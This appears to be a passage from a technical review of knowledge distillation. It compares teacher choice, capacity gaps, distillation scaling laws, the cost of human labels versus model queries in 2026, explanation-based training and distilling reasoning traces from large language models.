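Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that a student trained from scratch copies a teacher better if the teacher was also trained from scratch. With real photographs, the student's agreement with the two ResNet teachers differs by only 1.1 points, and the difference comes entirely from shared mistakes. The student made the same error as the scratch-trained ResNet on about 3% of test images, and the same error as the pre-trained one on about 1%. It shared slightly more right answers with the pre-trained teacher. For accuracy, either teacher would have worked equally well.

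With generated images, the choice of teacher affects the student's accuracy, and the more accurate teacher produced the less accurate student. The student of a 93.6%-accurate teacher agreed with it on 68.3% of images, so the student must be right on at least 61.9% of them. The student of a 97.1%-accurate teacher agreed with it on 51.0%, so that student can be right on at most 53.9%, which is at least eight percentage points lower.

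A mismatch in starting weights may not be the whole reason. Pre-trained ResNet-18 students also did worst with the pre-trained teacher on the full set of generated images, reaching 73.8% accuracy, compared with 77.1% and 78.9% with the other two teachers. The pre-trained teacher put 96.8% of generated images in the intended class, more than the other teachers, so its labels may have carried little information about it beyond each image's intended class. Atli and colleagues' pre-trained students, which trained on real photographs from ImageNet, learned much better from pre-trained teachers.

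The same experiments suggest choosing the student's size based on the amount of data rather than the teacher's size. When the teacher was the scratch-trained ResNet-34, a pre-trained ResNet-18 student reached 82.3% with 1,000 images, while a student with the teacher's design reached 79.4%. With 45,000 images, the larger student scored higher, at 96.7% against 95.3%. The laboratory can test candidate designs on its own labelled photographs before it sends any queries.

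A pre-trained student can also outperform a weaker teacher. The ResNet-34 student reached 96.3% accuracy with labels from SimpleNet, which was 91.8% accurate. SimpleNet presumably made fewer mistakes on the images it labeled, because it had trained on them.

To compare transfer sets, Oliynyk and colleagues also used CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. These are the results for a pre-trained ResNet-18 student and the pre-trained teacher, in percent:

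| Transfer images | CIFAR-10 accuracy, 1,000 images | CIFAR-10 accuracy, 45,000 images | Accuracy on held-back transfer images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.6 | 95.4 | about the same |
| CINIC-10 | 73.2 | 91.4 | 77.5 |
| Generated | 66.8 | 73.8 | 97.7 |

The last column, for students trained on 45,000 images, indicates how hard each collection is to classify. The CINIC-10 pictures are harder than the photographs the student will face, and the generated ones are much easier. Oliynyk and colleagues infer that a transfer set should be at least as complex as the task. But there is only one collection of each kind, so realism could explain the result just as well as complexity. Either way, testing the student on more generated images would mislead a laboratory, which would expect 98% accuracy and get 74%. Training on a thousand real photographs also gave almost nine points higher accuracy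 than training on 45,000 generated ones.

### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

A small student may not learn most from the most accurate teacher, which researchers call the capacity gap. For example, Menon and colleagues' 8-layer student learned most from a 14-layer teacher. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, found a more extreme case on ImageNet, where a ResNet-18 student did worse with every teacher they tried than when trained from scratch. The table gives error rates in percent.

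| Teacher | Teacher's error | Student's error | Student's error, distillation stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.24 | – |
| ResNet-18 | 30.24 | 30.57 | 29.01 |
| ResNet-34 | 26.70 | 30.79 | 29.16 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.85 | 30.95 | 29.35 |

Distillation helped at first and did harm only towards the end of training. Cho and Hariharan argue that this happens because a small network can't fit both the teacher's probabilities and the true labels of a million images, so matching the teacher more closely makes it less accurate on the labels. They therefore dropped the teacher's term from the loss partway through and finished training on labels alone. This made distillation worthwhile with all three teachers, as the last column shows, but the strongest teacher still produced the weakest student.

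They also tried stopping the teacher's training early. A ResNet-50 stopped after 35 passes had an error of 27.01%, three points higher than the fully trained one, yet its student's error fell from 29.35% to 29.05%. They don't report repeated runs for ImageNet, and the differences in this experiment are small. On CIFAR-10, where they ran everything five times, small students again did best with medium-sized teachers.

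*Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2019) reports the same rise and fall from distilling networks of 4 to 10 layers into a 2-layer one. A larger teacher is right more often, which helps the student. But its function is harder for a small network to imitate, and its probabilities are closer to hard labels. These near-hard probabilities are probably the lesser problem, since the gap remained when Cho and Hariharan raised the temperature to 20.

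Mirzadeh and colleagues' remedy was a teacher assistant, a medium-sized network that learns from the teacher and then teaches the student. These are their accuracies in percent:

| Student and task | No teacher | Distilled directly | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 70.16 | 72.57 | 73.51 |
| 2-layer network, CIFAR-100 | 41.09 | 44.57 | 44.92 |
| Small ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 88.52 | 88.65 | 88.98 |
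| Small ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 61.37 | 61.41 | 61.82 |
| Small ResNet, ImageNet | 65.20 | 66.60 | 67.36 |

Adding the assistant, a medium-sized network between the large teacher and the student, raises accuracy by 0.3 to 0.9 points. Each accuracy is the best test result from 120 trials with different settings, so the smaller gains could be luck. Cho and Hariharan tried the same kind of chain on CIFAR-10 and got an error of 8.0% with or without the intermediate step. Using the medium network as the only teacher gave 7.7%. For the laboratory, trying a medium-sized teacher is simpler than building a chain.

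Some of the harm that Cho and Hariharan measured must come from the training procedure, because Beyer and colleagues later beat label training on ImageNet by four points with patient distillation. Researchers have also found the capacity gap in language models, and small models' difficulty learning from long reasoning traces may be related.

A simplified version of a proof in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, by Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple, shows how a better teacher can produce a worse student. Suppose the right answer is the sum of four patterns, each with a strength of 1. The squares of a network's strengths can add up to at most 1, and the student can represent only the first pattern.

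- A weak teacher that knows only the first pattern gives it a strength of 1. Its squared error is 3, one for each missing pattern. The student copies it exactly and also has an error of 3.
- A strong teacher that knows all four patterns has to give each a strength of 0.5. Its squared error is 4 × 0.25 = 1, much better than the weak teacher's. The student copies the 0.5 for the first pattern, and its error is 0.25 + 3 = 3.25.

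Part of the strong teacher's limited strength goes to patterns that the student can't use. Real networks have no such exact limit, but Busbridge and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained small networks on an artificial puzzle. Students got worse when the teacher was too large or when a teacher of fixed size trained on too much data. The gap therefore depends on both the teacher's size and how much it has learned, which fits Cho and Hariharan's success with half-trained teachers.

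### Students that could match the teacher but don't

Size can't explain why a student fails to match a teacher of the same architecture, because the student would agree perfectly if it had the teacher's weights. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distilled a ResNet-20 into another ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100. The student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000 passes.

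To find the cause, they started students from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training settled on a poor solution when the teacher's share of the blend was 25% or less, but at 37.5% the student agreed with the teacher nearly 100% of the time. A good solution therefore exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it when the student starts too far from the teacher's weights.

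Stanton and colleagues found that starting the student from the teacher's initial random weights made almost no difference. The student agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images with those weights and 77.2% without them. In the subliminal learning experiments, by contrast, the result depended on shared starting weights. The student there trained only on noise, while Stanton and colleagues' students trained on real photographs and the teacher's class probabilities, which are informative whatever the starting weights.

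When Stanton and colleagues added synthetic images to the transfer set, the student agreed with the teacher slightly more on the test images but less on the transfer set, because it had more data to fit. Making the student larger also had little effect on agreement.

Whether the laboratory should mind a student disagreeing with its teacher depends on how good the teacher is. When teacher and student had the same design and the same data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, and closer agreement made it less accurate. With three networks combined as the teacher, closer agreement made the student slightly more accurate. Even then, high agreement is weak evidence that the student has learned from its teacher. Students of a different, independently trained teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did, because accurate networks give the same right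 answers.

### A scaling law for distilled language models

Busbridge and colleagues measured how these influences combine in language models. Their teachers and students had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's full probabilities, at a temperature of 1, and on different text from the teacher's. The results fit this formula:

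$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\,\tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

The variables are:

- $L_S$, the distilled student's loss on new text;
- $L_T$, the teacher's loss on new text;
- $N_S$, the number of parameters in the student;
- $D_S$, the number of tokens in the student's transfer set;
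- $\tilde L_S$, the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on $D_S$ tokens.

The other letters are constants that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their experiments. The formula's predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses.

The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text. The other terms depend on the teacher. A better teacher lowers the first term, $L_T$, but raises the second, which measures how far the student falls short of its teacher. Beyond some point the second term rises more than the first falls, and the student gets worse. The ratio $L_T/\tilde L_S$ compares the teacher's loss with the loss the student could reach alone, and the constant $d_1$ marks the ratio at which the teacher's influence changes. The formula doesn't include the teacher's size, so a small teacher with long training and a large one with short training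 produce equally good students if their losses are equal.

Busbridge and colleagues then compared distillation with ordinary training at equal cost. They found that distillation is more efficient only if two conditions hold:

1. The student's budget of tokens or computation is below a threshold, which is higher for larger students.
2. The teacher already exists, or will have other uses besides training this one student.

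The reason for the second condition is clear from the computation involved, which is roughly

$$C \approx 3F(N_S)\,D_S + F(N_T)\,D_S + 3F(N_T)\,D_T$$

where $F(N)$ is the number of operations a model with $N$ parameters needs to process one token, about $2N$. The three terms are the student's training, the teacher's answers and the teacher's own training on $D_T$ tokens. Take a teacher with 7.75 billion parameters, one of those in the study, which trained on about 155 billion tokens. Suppose it teaches a student with 500 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. The student's training then takes about 0.03 × 10²¹ operations, the teacher's answers 0.16 × 10²¹, and the teacher's training 7.2 × 10²¹. The teacher's training is about 97% of the total.

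When the computation used to train the teacher was included, ordinary training always produced a student at least as good for the same total computation. Someone who downloads a public model or copies one without permission avoids that computation because another organization has already trained the model. They still have to run the teacher to produce its answers, which in this example takes five times as much computation as training the student. Without a teacher, the student could therefore read about six times as much text for the same total computation. With a paid service, the user pays a price per query instead of running the teacher. Such a service may also return only text, and Busbridge and colleagues did not test whether their law holds without the full probabilities.

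In one example, distillation needs about two thirds of the tokens and three quarters of the computation of ordinary training to bring a student with 500 million parameters to a loss of 2.4. For a student with 10 billion parameters and a target loss of 2.2, it needs about half of each.

The paper reports these savings for the case where total compute includes the teacher's training. This looks like a mistake, because the same appendix says distillation always does worse than training from scratch in that case, and the figures make sense only if the teacher already exists. The figures also assume an ideal teacher for each student. When the total includes the compute for the teacher's answers but not for its training, the ideal teacher is trained on 10¹⁷ tokens, far more text than anyone has. With a real teacher, the savings would probably be smaller.

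### Why enough data removes the advantage

A student's size and design determine which functions it can represent. A teacher doesn't change that and only helps the student find a good function sooner. With unlimited text, ordinary training approaches the lowest loss a network of that size can reach. Distillation can at best match that, and with an imperfect teacher it falls short, as it did for Lanzillotta and colleagues' students once they had more data than their teacher.

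Busbridge and colleagues calculate that distillation takes less compute than ordinary training for most target losses, but more as the target nears the student's limit. They suggest starting with distillation and switching to ordinary training later, though they didn't test this. Cho and Hariharan had done almost exactly that with images in 2019, and their distillation worked because of it.

A language-model developer with enough text and computation can always pass the threshold. The laboratory's 1,000 labels are probably far below any threshold, and if the classifier already exists, both conditions favour distillation. But the law applies only to comparisons between a distilled student and the same student trained from random weights. It does not cover the pre-trained network that the laboratory could download instead.

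## Spending a fixed budget on labels or on distillation in language tasks

A laboratory with some money can buy human labels or a teacher's answers. Shafran and colleagues compare the two with an inequality. Suppose that one route needs $n$ human labels at a price of $p$ each, and the other needs $n_a$ queries at a price of $p_a$ each. If collecting an input costs $c$ on the first route and $c_a$ on the second, the teacher saves money when

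$$n_a\,(p_a+c_a) \;<\; n\,(p+c)$$

For CIFAR-10, if photographs are free and $2,400 buys labels at 4 cents each, the break-even price is $0.00012 per query for 20 million generated inputs, or $0.80 per query for 3,000 in-domain photographs.

The second figure greatly overstates the teacher's value. The inequality is useful only if both routes produce equally good students. But $2,400 buys enough labels to train a network to about 95% accuracy, while Shafran and colleagues' students reached only 79% even with 5,000 teacher answers. Those students did about as well with true labels for the same photographs, so 3,000 queries should be compared with 3,000 human labels. Those labels cost $120, which puts the break-even price at 4 cents per query.

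The same correction makes data-free distillation look even worse, because the 250 true labels with which MixMatch matched its accuracy would cost only $10.

Collecting inputs can cost more than labelling them or using a teacher. If a medical scan costs $5 to obtain and $1 to label, 1,000 labelled scans cost $6,000, and a teacher that labelled them for free would save only $1,000. A teacher saves the most when unlabelled inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive, as is often the case with text, where a label may require someone to read a paragraph carefully.

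### Hiring people or renting processors

The inequality leaves out computation, which can be the main expense when the teacher is a large language model. Kang, Xu and Ritter (2023), in *Distill or Annotate?*, included it. They wanted the best possible version of T5-Small, a language model with 60 million parameters, and started with a set of labelled examples and some extra money. They compared two ways to spend it:

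1. Buy more human labels and train T5-Small on all the labels.
2. Rent processors, fine-tune the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL on the existing labels, and train T5-Small to match its probabilities on unlabelled text.

Human labels cost between 13 and 37 cents each, depending on the task, and a processor cost $1.875 per hour. Unlabelled text and pre-training were free. Both models were already pre-trained, so neither route is training from scratch.

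The table shows what an extra $100 bought on each of the six tasks. The entity recognition task is to mark reagents, devices and similar items in laboratory instructions. The larger starting set was 5,000 labels, except for writing paraphrases and answering questions, where it was 10,000. All scores run from 0 to 100, but they measure different things and are comparable only within a task.

| Task | Price per label | 1,000 labels, then more labels | 1,000 labels, then distillation | Larger set, then more labels | Larger set, then distillation |
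|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity recognition | $0.26 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Stance of a tweet on a claim | $0.36 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 50.7 | 52.4 |
| Fact checking | $0.13 | 49.7 | 71.6 | 68.1 | 74.3 |
| Recognizing paraphrases | $0.20 | 53.1 | 79.1 | 77.4 | 80.6 |
| Writing paraphrases | $0.37 | 57.7 | 60.3 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| Answering questions | $0.13 | 4.5 | 13.0 | 10.4 | 16.3 |

Distillation wins ten of the twelve comparisons. It loses the other two because fine-tuning the teacher on more labels takes more computation. For entity recognition with 5,000 labels, fine-tuning the teacher costs $67.50 of the $100 budget, which leaves enough to distil on only 7,000 sentences. With a $200 budget, the student can train on 30,000 sentences, and distillation leads by 71.8 to 68.6.

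Once the laboratory has paid for the teacher, distilling on more inputs is cheap. Distilling on 100,000 sentences of laboratory instructions cost $435, or about 0.4 cents per sentence, which is a sixtieth of the price of a human label.

Kang and colleagues also calculated how much human labelling it would take to match distillation. Both routes in the next table start with 5,000 labels, and the table shows only the costs beyond those. Distillation used 100,000 unlabelled inputs.

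| Task | Distillation | Cost of a similar score with labels | All available labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity recognition | 70.6 for $502 | $1,300 | 71.1 for $1,800 |
| Fact checking | 74.2 for $101 | $1,032 | 76.9 for $12,899 |
| Recognizing paraphrases | 80.9 for $161 | $1,980 | 87.5 for $17,443 |
| Answering questions | 17.8 for $148 | $3,321 | 26.2 for $9,981 |

On these four tasks, labels cost about 2.6 to 22 times as much as distillation for a similar score. On the other two, labels never matched distillation's score. For paraphrase writing, the score was 69.3 with $14,469 of labels and 73.8 with $245 of distillation.

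With enough labels, though, T5-Small didn't need a teacher. It scored 87.5 at recognizing paraphrases, three points above the teacher, which had been trained on only 5,000 labels. The students in Lanzillotta and colleagues' image experiments also outperformed a fixed teacher once they had enough labels.

### What the teacher contributes

In these comparisons, the distilled student is trained on far more text than the label-trained one. For $500, the laboratory could buy 1,923 labelled sentences or distil on 111,000 unlabelled ones. To test whether the amount of text explains the difference, Kang and colleagues kept the 100,000 unlabelled inputs but replaced the large teacher with another T5-Small trained on the same 5,000 labels.

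The new students did no better than their teacher on five of the six tasks, and only 0.4 points better on fact checking. They scored 65.2 on entity recognition and 3.8 on question answering, compared with 70.6 and 17.8 for students of the large teacher. More text therefore helps only when the teacher is stronger than the student. With a strong teacher, the entity-recognition student gained 6.5 points when the number of sentences rose from 7,000 to 30,000.

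The large teacher's advantage must come mostly from its size and pre-training, since it had the same labels as the small one. But it still needs some labels. With only 100, its accuracy on fact checking was 49.7%, no better than guessing between two answers, and its student scored the same. On writing paraphrases, distillation did much worse than buying labels, scoring 41.0 against 59.5 after an extra $300 was spent. On answering questions, the student still gained from the teacher, scoring 11.0 against 4.2 for a student trained on bought labels.

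Using a smaller teacher doesn't necessarily save money. When the budget for a paraphrasing task was small, students distilled from teachers with 770 million and 3 billion parameters did worse than a T5-Small trained on bought labels, while the student of the 11-billion-parameter teacher did better.

### A stronger small model

The biggest gains in these experiments are largely due to a weak baseline. On fact checking, T5-Small scored 49.7% after training on 1,000 labels plus 775 more bought with the extra $100, so it had learned nothing useful. Kang and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each model. They used the same learning rate almost everywhere but raised it for T5-Small on question answering, because otherwise the model didn't learn at all. A learning rate that was too low may also have held it back on fact checking.

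Other small pre-trained models did much better with the same labels. The next table compares them after an extra $300 on the stance task and $150 on fact checking. DistilBERT is about the same size as T5-Small, and BERT-Base is nearly twice as large.

| Model and use of the extra money | Stance, 1,000 labels | Stance, 5,000 labels | Fact checking, 1,000 labels | Fact checking, 5,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
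| T5-Small, more labels | 44.7 | 50.3 | 49.8 | 68.9 |
| DistilBERT, more labels | 56.3 | 57.5 | 69.9 | 73.5 |
| BERT-Base, more labels | 56.0 | 59.0 | 70.7 | 73.1 |
| T5-Small, distillation | 56.9 | 60.5 | 71.7 | 74.8 |

Distillation beats T5-Small by 6 to 22 points, but it beats the better of DistilBERT and BERT-Base by only 0.6 to 1.5 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so leads that small could be due to chance. Of those two models, only DistilBERT is itself a product of distillation, because its makers trained it to imitate BERT during pre-training.

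Kang and colleagues did not test whether DistilBERT or BERT-Base might also have gained from the large teacher. Their results are good evidence that distillation can help a small model that learns badly from labels, but much weaker evidence that a laboratory should rent processors for distillation before trying a different small model, which costs nothing.

### Buying explanations as well as labels

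A language model can also explain its answers, and a student can learn from the explanations. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, as the teacher. The method has three steps:

1. Show the teacher about ten examples, each with an explanation and an answer.
2. Have it write an explanation and an answer for every training input.
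3. Train a small pre-trained model on two separate tasks, giving the answer and writing the explanation. A marker at the start of the input indicates which one is wanted.

If someone has 16 square feet of carpet for a room 11 feet by 15, for instance, the explanation states that the area is length times width. A student that sees only the final number would have to work out that rule from many examples. The loss is

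$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{explanation}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the explanations. The first term can use human labels or, where there are none, the teacher's answers. In use, the student gives only the answer, so the explanations add nothing to its running cost.

The table shows results for a 220-million-parameter student, using human labels. In the first two tasks, the student judges whether one sentence follows from another. The third task is common-sense questions, and the fourth is arithmetic word problems. The first three rows give percent accuracy using all the labels.

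| | e-SNLI | ANLI | CQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Labels and explanations as separate tasks | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |
| Explanation and label in one answer | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| *Share of labels needed to beat the first row* | *12.5%* | *25%* | *75%* | *80%* |

On e-SNLI, training with explanations on an eighth of the labels beats training without them on all the labels. With all the labels, explanations add only 1.1 points, but accuracy on this task rises so slowly that matching even a small improvement takes many more labels. The six-point gain on ANLI is more impressive. SVAMP has only about 800 problems, so saving 20% of the labels saves about 160.

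The explanations helped much less when the student had to write one before every answer. On two tasks, the student then did slightly worse than with labels alone. The quality of the explanations also mattered. When a 20-billion-parameter teacher wrote them, the gain on SVAMP fell from 2.9 points to 0.4, although most of the gain on ANLI remained. Each student was trained for one narrow task, so the results provide little evidence about general reasoning ability.

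### Explanations and overconfidence

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026) measured how the benefit of explanations changes with the amount of data. Their teacher, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, sorted computer-generated financial headlines into 35 classes, such as takeovers and product recalls. The students were copies of the teacher pruned to half its size. The teacher also supplied the test answers, so the results measure fidelity to the teacher.

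An explanation can be hundreds of tokens long, while a label is only a few. When Ghita and colleagues trained on both without weighting them, the explanation dominated the loss and training became unstable. So they averaged the loss over each part separately and weighted the two averages equally. With this change, students that learned from the teacher's probabilities for both parts classified headlines best at every dataset size. Students that learned from its probabilities for the label alone were most accurate at 50,000 to 100,000 headlines, and their accuracy collapsed at 400,000.

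Temperatures above 1 made the students much worse, unlike in most of the image experiments. This may be because language models have huge vocabularies, so a higher temperature gives more probability to thousands of irrelevant tokens.

Ghita and colleagues also tried LoRA, a cheaper method that freezes the student's weights and trains a small number of added ones. These students learned from the teacher's written explanations and labels, but not its probabilities. Accuracy peaked at 83% with 25,000 to 50,000 headlines, then settled near 82%. The students' probability estimates first improved and then got worse as the number of explanations grew.

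One measure was the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave to the correct class. If a student misclassifies a headline and gives the correct class a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.3. If it gives the correct class 0.001, the penalty is 6.9, though either answer counts as one error in the accuracy. A student can therefore get worse on this measure while its accuracy hardly changes.

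Ghita and colleagues suggest that the long explanations compete with the labels for the limited capacity of the added weights. Alternatively, the student may give a class nearly all the probability because it has already written an explanation supporting it. LoRA students trained on labels alone kept improving with more data, but their added weights differed in number and position, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. The experiments also cover only one task and one teacher. Still, a laboratory that needs reliable probabilities, for example to decide which cases a person should check, should measure that reliability as well as accuracy when it adds explanations.

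### Prices in 2026

Model answers have become much cheaper since Kang and colleagues' study, which also tried buying labels from GPT-3.5 at $20 per million tokens. Each query included 32 worked examples, so a label for entity recognition took about 2,300 tokens and cost 4.6 cents. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by about 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens. OpenAI lists that model's successor, GPT-6 Luna, at 10 cents and its most capable GPT-6 model, Astra, at $10.

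If nearly all of those 2,300 tokens are input, the same label costs about 0.02 cents from Luna and 2.3 cents from Astra. The $200 that bought 4,347 labels from GPT-3.5 would buy roughly 870,000 from Luna. But output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, so a label costs much more if the model reasons at length before answering.

The choice of model now matters more than the general price level. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) found that models doing the same kind of work cost from $0.00002 to $0.28 per answer, a 14,000-fold difference. The most expensive models can cost about as much as human annotators. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports £0.41 for an example labelled by three crowdworkers and an estimated $0.36 for one labelled by GPT-5.2 Pro. A model run on one's own machines would cost at most about a quarter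 of a cent per example.

Human labels show no such fall. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers decided whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Their labels cost 41 cents per example, but many workers were too careless for the researchers to use their answers, which raised the cost to 93 cents per usable example. Labels from local students cost 69 cents.

For photographs, the prices are close to those in the laboratory's example. *Amazon Rekognition*, an image-recognition service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, costs 0.1 cents per picture for the first million and 0.08 cents after that. *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice*, AWS's list of allowed payments for human tasks, starts at 1.2 cents for classifying an image. On the price page for *Amazon Augmented AI*, its human-review service, AWS recommends several reviewers per item. Three reviewers at the lowest rate would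 cost 3.6 cents, close to Shafran and colleagues' 4 cents.

A query therefore costs about a fortieth as much as a human label, which favours distilling from the teacher whenever the laboratory has in-domain photographs. Even at $0.0008, a query is nearly seven times too expensive for data-free distillation to break even.

### Human and model labels compared

Cheap labels are good value only if students learn as much from them as from expensive ones. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, tested this on German TikTok comments, some of them hostile to immigrants. They trained four small pre-trained models on labels from crowdworkers or from GPT-5.2, then evaluated them on 1,200 other comments that several people had labelled. The table gives the F1 score, averaged over the two classes and ten training runs. The costs are the researchers' own figures.

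| Small model | 3,800 human labels ($316) | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels ($4) | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels ($28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGBERT | 72.6 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| gbert-base | 73.5 | 73.6 | 75.9 |
| xlm-r-base | 72.5 | 72.4 | 75.2 |
| german-bert | 74.0 | 73.6 | 71.8 |

With equal numbers of labels, the two sources of labels worked about equally well, except that ModernGBERT did better with GPT-5.2. This agrees with Shafran and colleagues' view of the teacher as a source of labels. Using six and a half times as many GPT-5.2 labels improved three of the four models and hurt the other, for an average gain of about one point. The main benefit is that a student of similar quality costs much less.

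Choosing more carefully which comments people label did not make up the difference. Hakimi and colleagues tried four methods for picking the most informative comments, and none reliably beat picking at random.

The saving is probably smaller than the table suggests. The price of 8.3 cents per human label is an average over all the comments, including test comments that three or six people labelled, while each training comment had only one annotator. The payments that Hakimi and colleagues report work out to about 4.3 cents per judgement in the main round, so the 3,800 training labels cost about $165, still about six times as much as all the GPT-5.2 labels. Having three people label each training comment would have made the human labels more reliable, but about three times as expensive.

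GPT-5.2 labeled each comment by answering two questions: whether it referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed them negatively. Labels from a single question about hostility were worse, and students trained on 3,800 of them scored 1.8 to 5 points lower. Even with two questions, GPT-5.2 marked comments on border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did. A student can learn such a bias from its teacher, and more labels from the same teacher won't correct it.

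Students of both GPT-5.2 and a Qwen model were also more confident when they were wrong than students of human labels. Students of human labels made 2% to 14% of their errors with confidence above 90%, compared with 11% to 30% for students of GPT-5.2 and 21% to 39% for students of Qwen. These students learned from labels without explanations, so explanations can't be the only cause of overconfidence.

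Kang and colleagues' main conclusion, that a teacher gives more accuracy per dollar than human labelling, still holds after the change in prices and is probably stronger now. Labelling did better in two cases because of the cost of fine-tuning the teacher, which a laboratory doesn't pay if it can give a model instructions instead. GPT-5.2 also did well without the thousand or more labels that T5-XXL needed, although a model may need them for a more unusual task.

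The advice about GPT-3.5 is out of date. For the same $200, labels from GPT-3.5 produced a worse student than distillation from a fine-tuned T5-XXL, but that result depended on GPT-3.5 costing 200 times as much as Luna and being a much weaker model. Fine-tuning a teacher could still be worthwhile for a specialized task, but the laboratory would probably have to use a model with public weights, since OpenAI no longer lets new customers fine-tune its models.

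Human labels are still needed for testing. Ghita and colleagues recommend having experts label a few hundred examples to choose the teacher and its instructions. In Hakimi and colleagues' study, the 1,200 test comments account for about $250 of the $416 spent on people, roughly nine times the cost of all the GPT-5.2 labels. A laboratory with 1,000 human labels may therefore do better to use several hundred to compare teachers and check the finished student than to train on all of them.

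## Copying reasoning from large language models

GPT-5.2's label for a TikTok comment is a single word. When a language model solves a mathematics problem, it may write thousands of words of working before its answer. This working is called a reasoning trace, and a student can train on all of it. People who copy a large language model often want its reasoning traces.

### What text provides and what it leaves out

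Suppose the laboratory also wants a small model that solves mathematics problems, and has 1,000 problems with known answers. The 1,000 hard labels for its photographs contain at most about 3,300 bits of information, because choosing one of ten equally likely classes takes 3.3 bits. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek's model of that name wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning for each problem from the 2024 mathematics competitions. Most tokens are easy to guess from the ones before, but if each gave the student only half a bit of new information, the reasoning for one problem would contain about 4,400 bits, more than all 1,000 image labels. This comparison is too favourable to text, because much of that information is about wording rather than mathematics.

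Each token is still a hard label, though. If the teacher picks tokens at random according to its probabilities $p_k$, and $q_k$ are the student's probabilities, then the student's average loss at that position is

$$-\sum_k p_k\log q_k \;=\; \sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k} \;-\; \sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

The first term on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that training on soft labels minimizes at a temperature of 1. The second term doesn't depend on the student. The student would therefore learn the same thing from unlimited text as from the full probabilities. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about whole traces in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*.

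Sampling noise matters when text is limited, as it did for the blurry cats. Suppose the teacher gives the word "so" a probability of 0.6 at some point in a solution. A student that sees the teacher's full probabilities can read this number directly. A student that sees only text would need about 96 samples at the same point to estimate it with a standard error of 0.05. Two solutions rarely pass through the same words, so the student has to combine evidence from similar points. If the teacher always writes its most probable token, the student cannot recover the 0.6 from any number of samples.

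One practical advantage of training on the teacher's text is that the teacher and student can have different vocabularies. Matching the teacher's probabilities directly requires the two models to share a list of tokens, or some way of converting between their lists.

Closed services usually show only the answer or a summary of the reasoning, not the full reasoning trace or the probabilities. The controlled experiments therefore mostly use teachers with public weights or services that showed their traces at the time.

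### Fine-tuning on traces

The basic method has five steps:

1. Collect questions of the kind the student should answer, and set some aside for testing.
2. Have the teacher write a reasoning trace and an answer for each of the others.
3. Discard unfinished or unreadable traces and, where the right answer is known, usually also traces that end in a wrong one.
4. Train a pre-trained student to predict every token of the trace and answer from the question and the tokens before it.
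5. Let the student answer the test questions on its own.

If the trace and answer together consist of the tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the loss in step 4 is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q(x_i \mid \text{question},\,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Unlike on-policy distillation, this method gives the student no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Because of step 3, the student may also learn from the true labels as well as from the teacher, so the labels may account for some of its accuracy.

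### Imitation against trial and error

In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned six public models on about 800,000 samples made with DeepSeek-R1. One was Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. DeepSeek also trained the same base model without a teacher, using reinforcement learning on its own solutions to mathematics, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps.

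In the table, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems and GPQA Diamond has 198 very hard science questions. All figures are percentages.

| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| *DeepSeek-R1, the teacher* | *79.8* | *97.3* | *71.5* | *65.9* |

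The distilled model scores higher on all four tests, with a lead of 26 points on AIME. That lead is almost as large, 83.3% against 60.0%, when each model answers every problem 64 times and only its most common answer is scored. The most common answer from the model trained by reinforcement learning is therefore wrong on some problems that the distilled model can solve, so inconsistency alone does not explain the gap.

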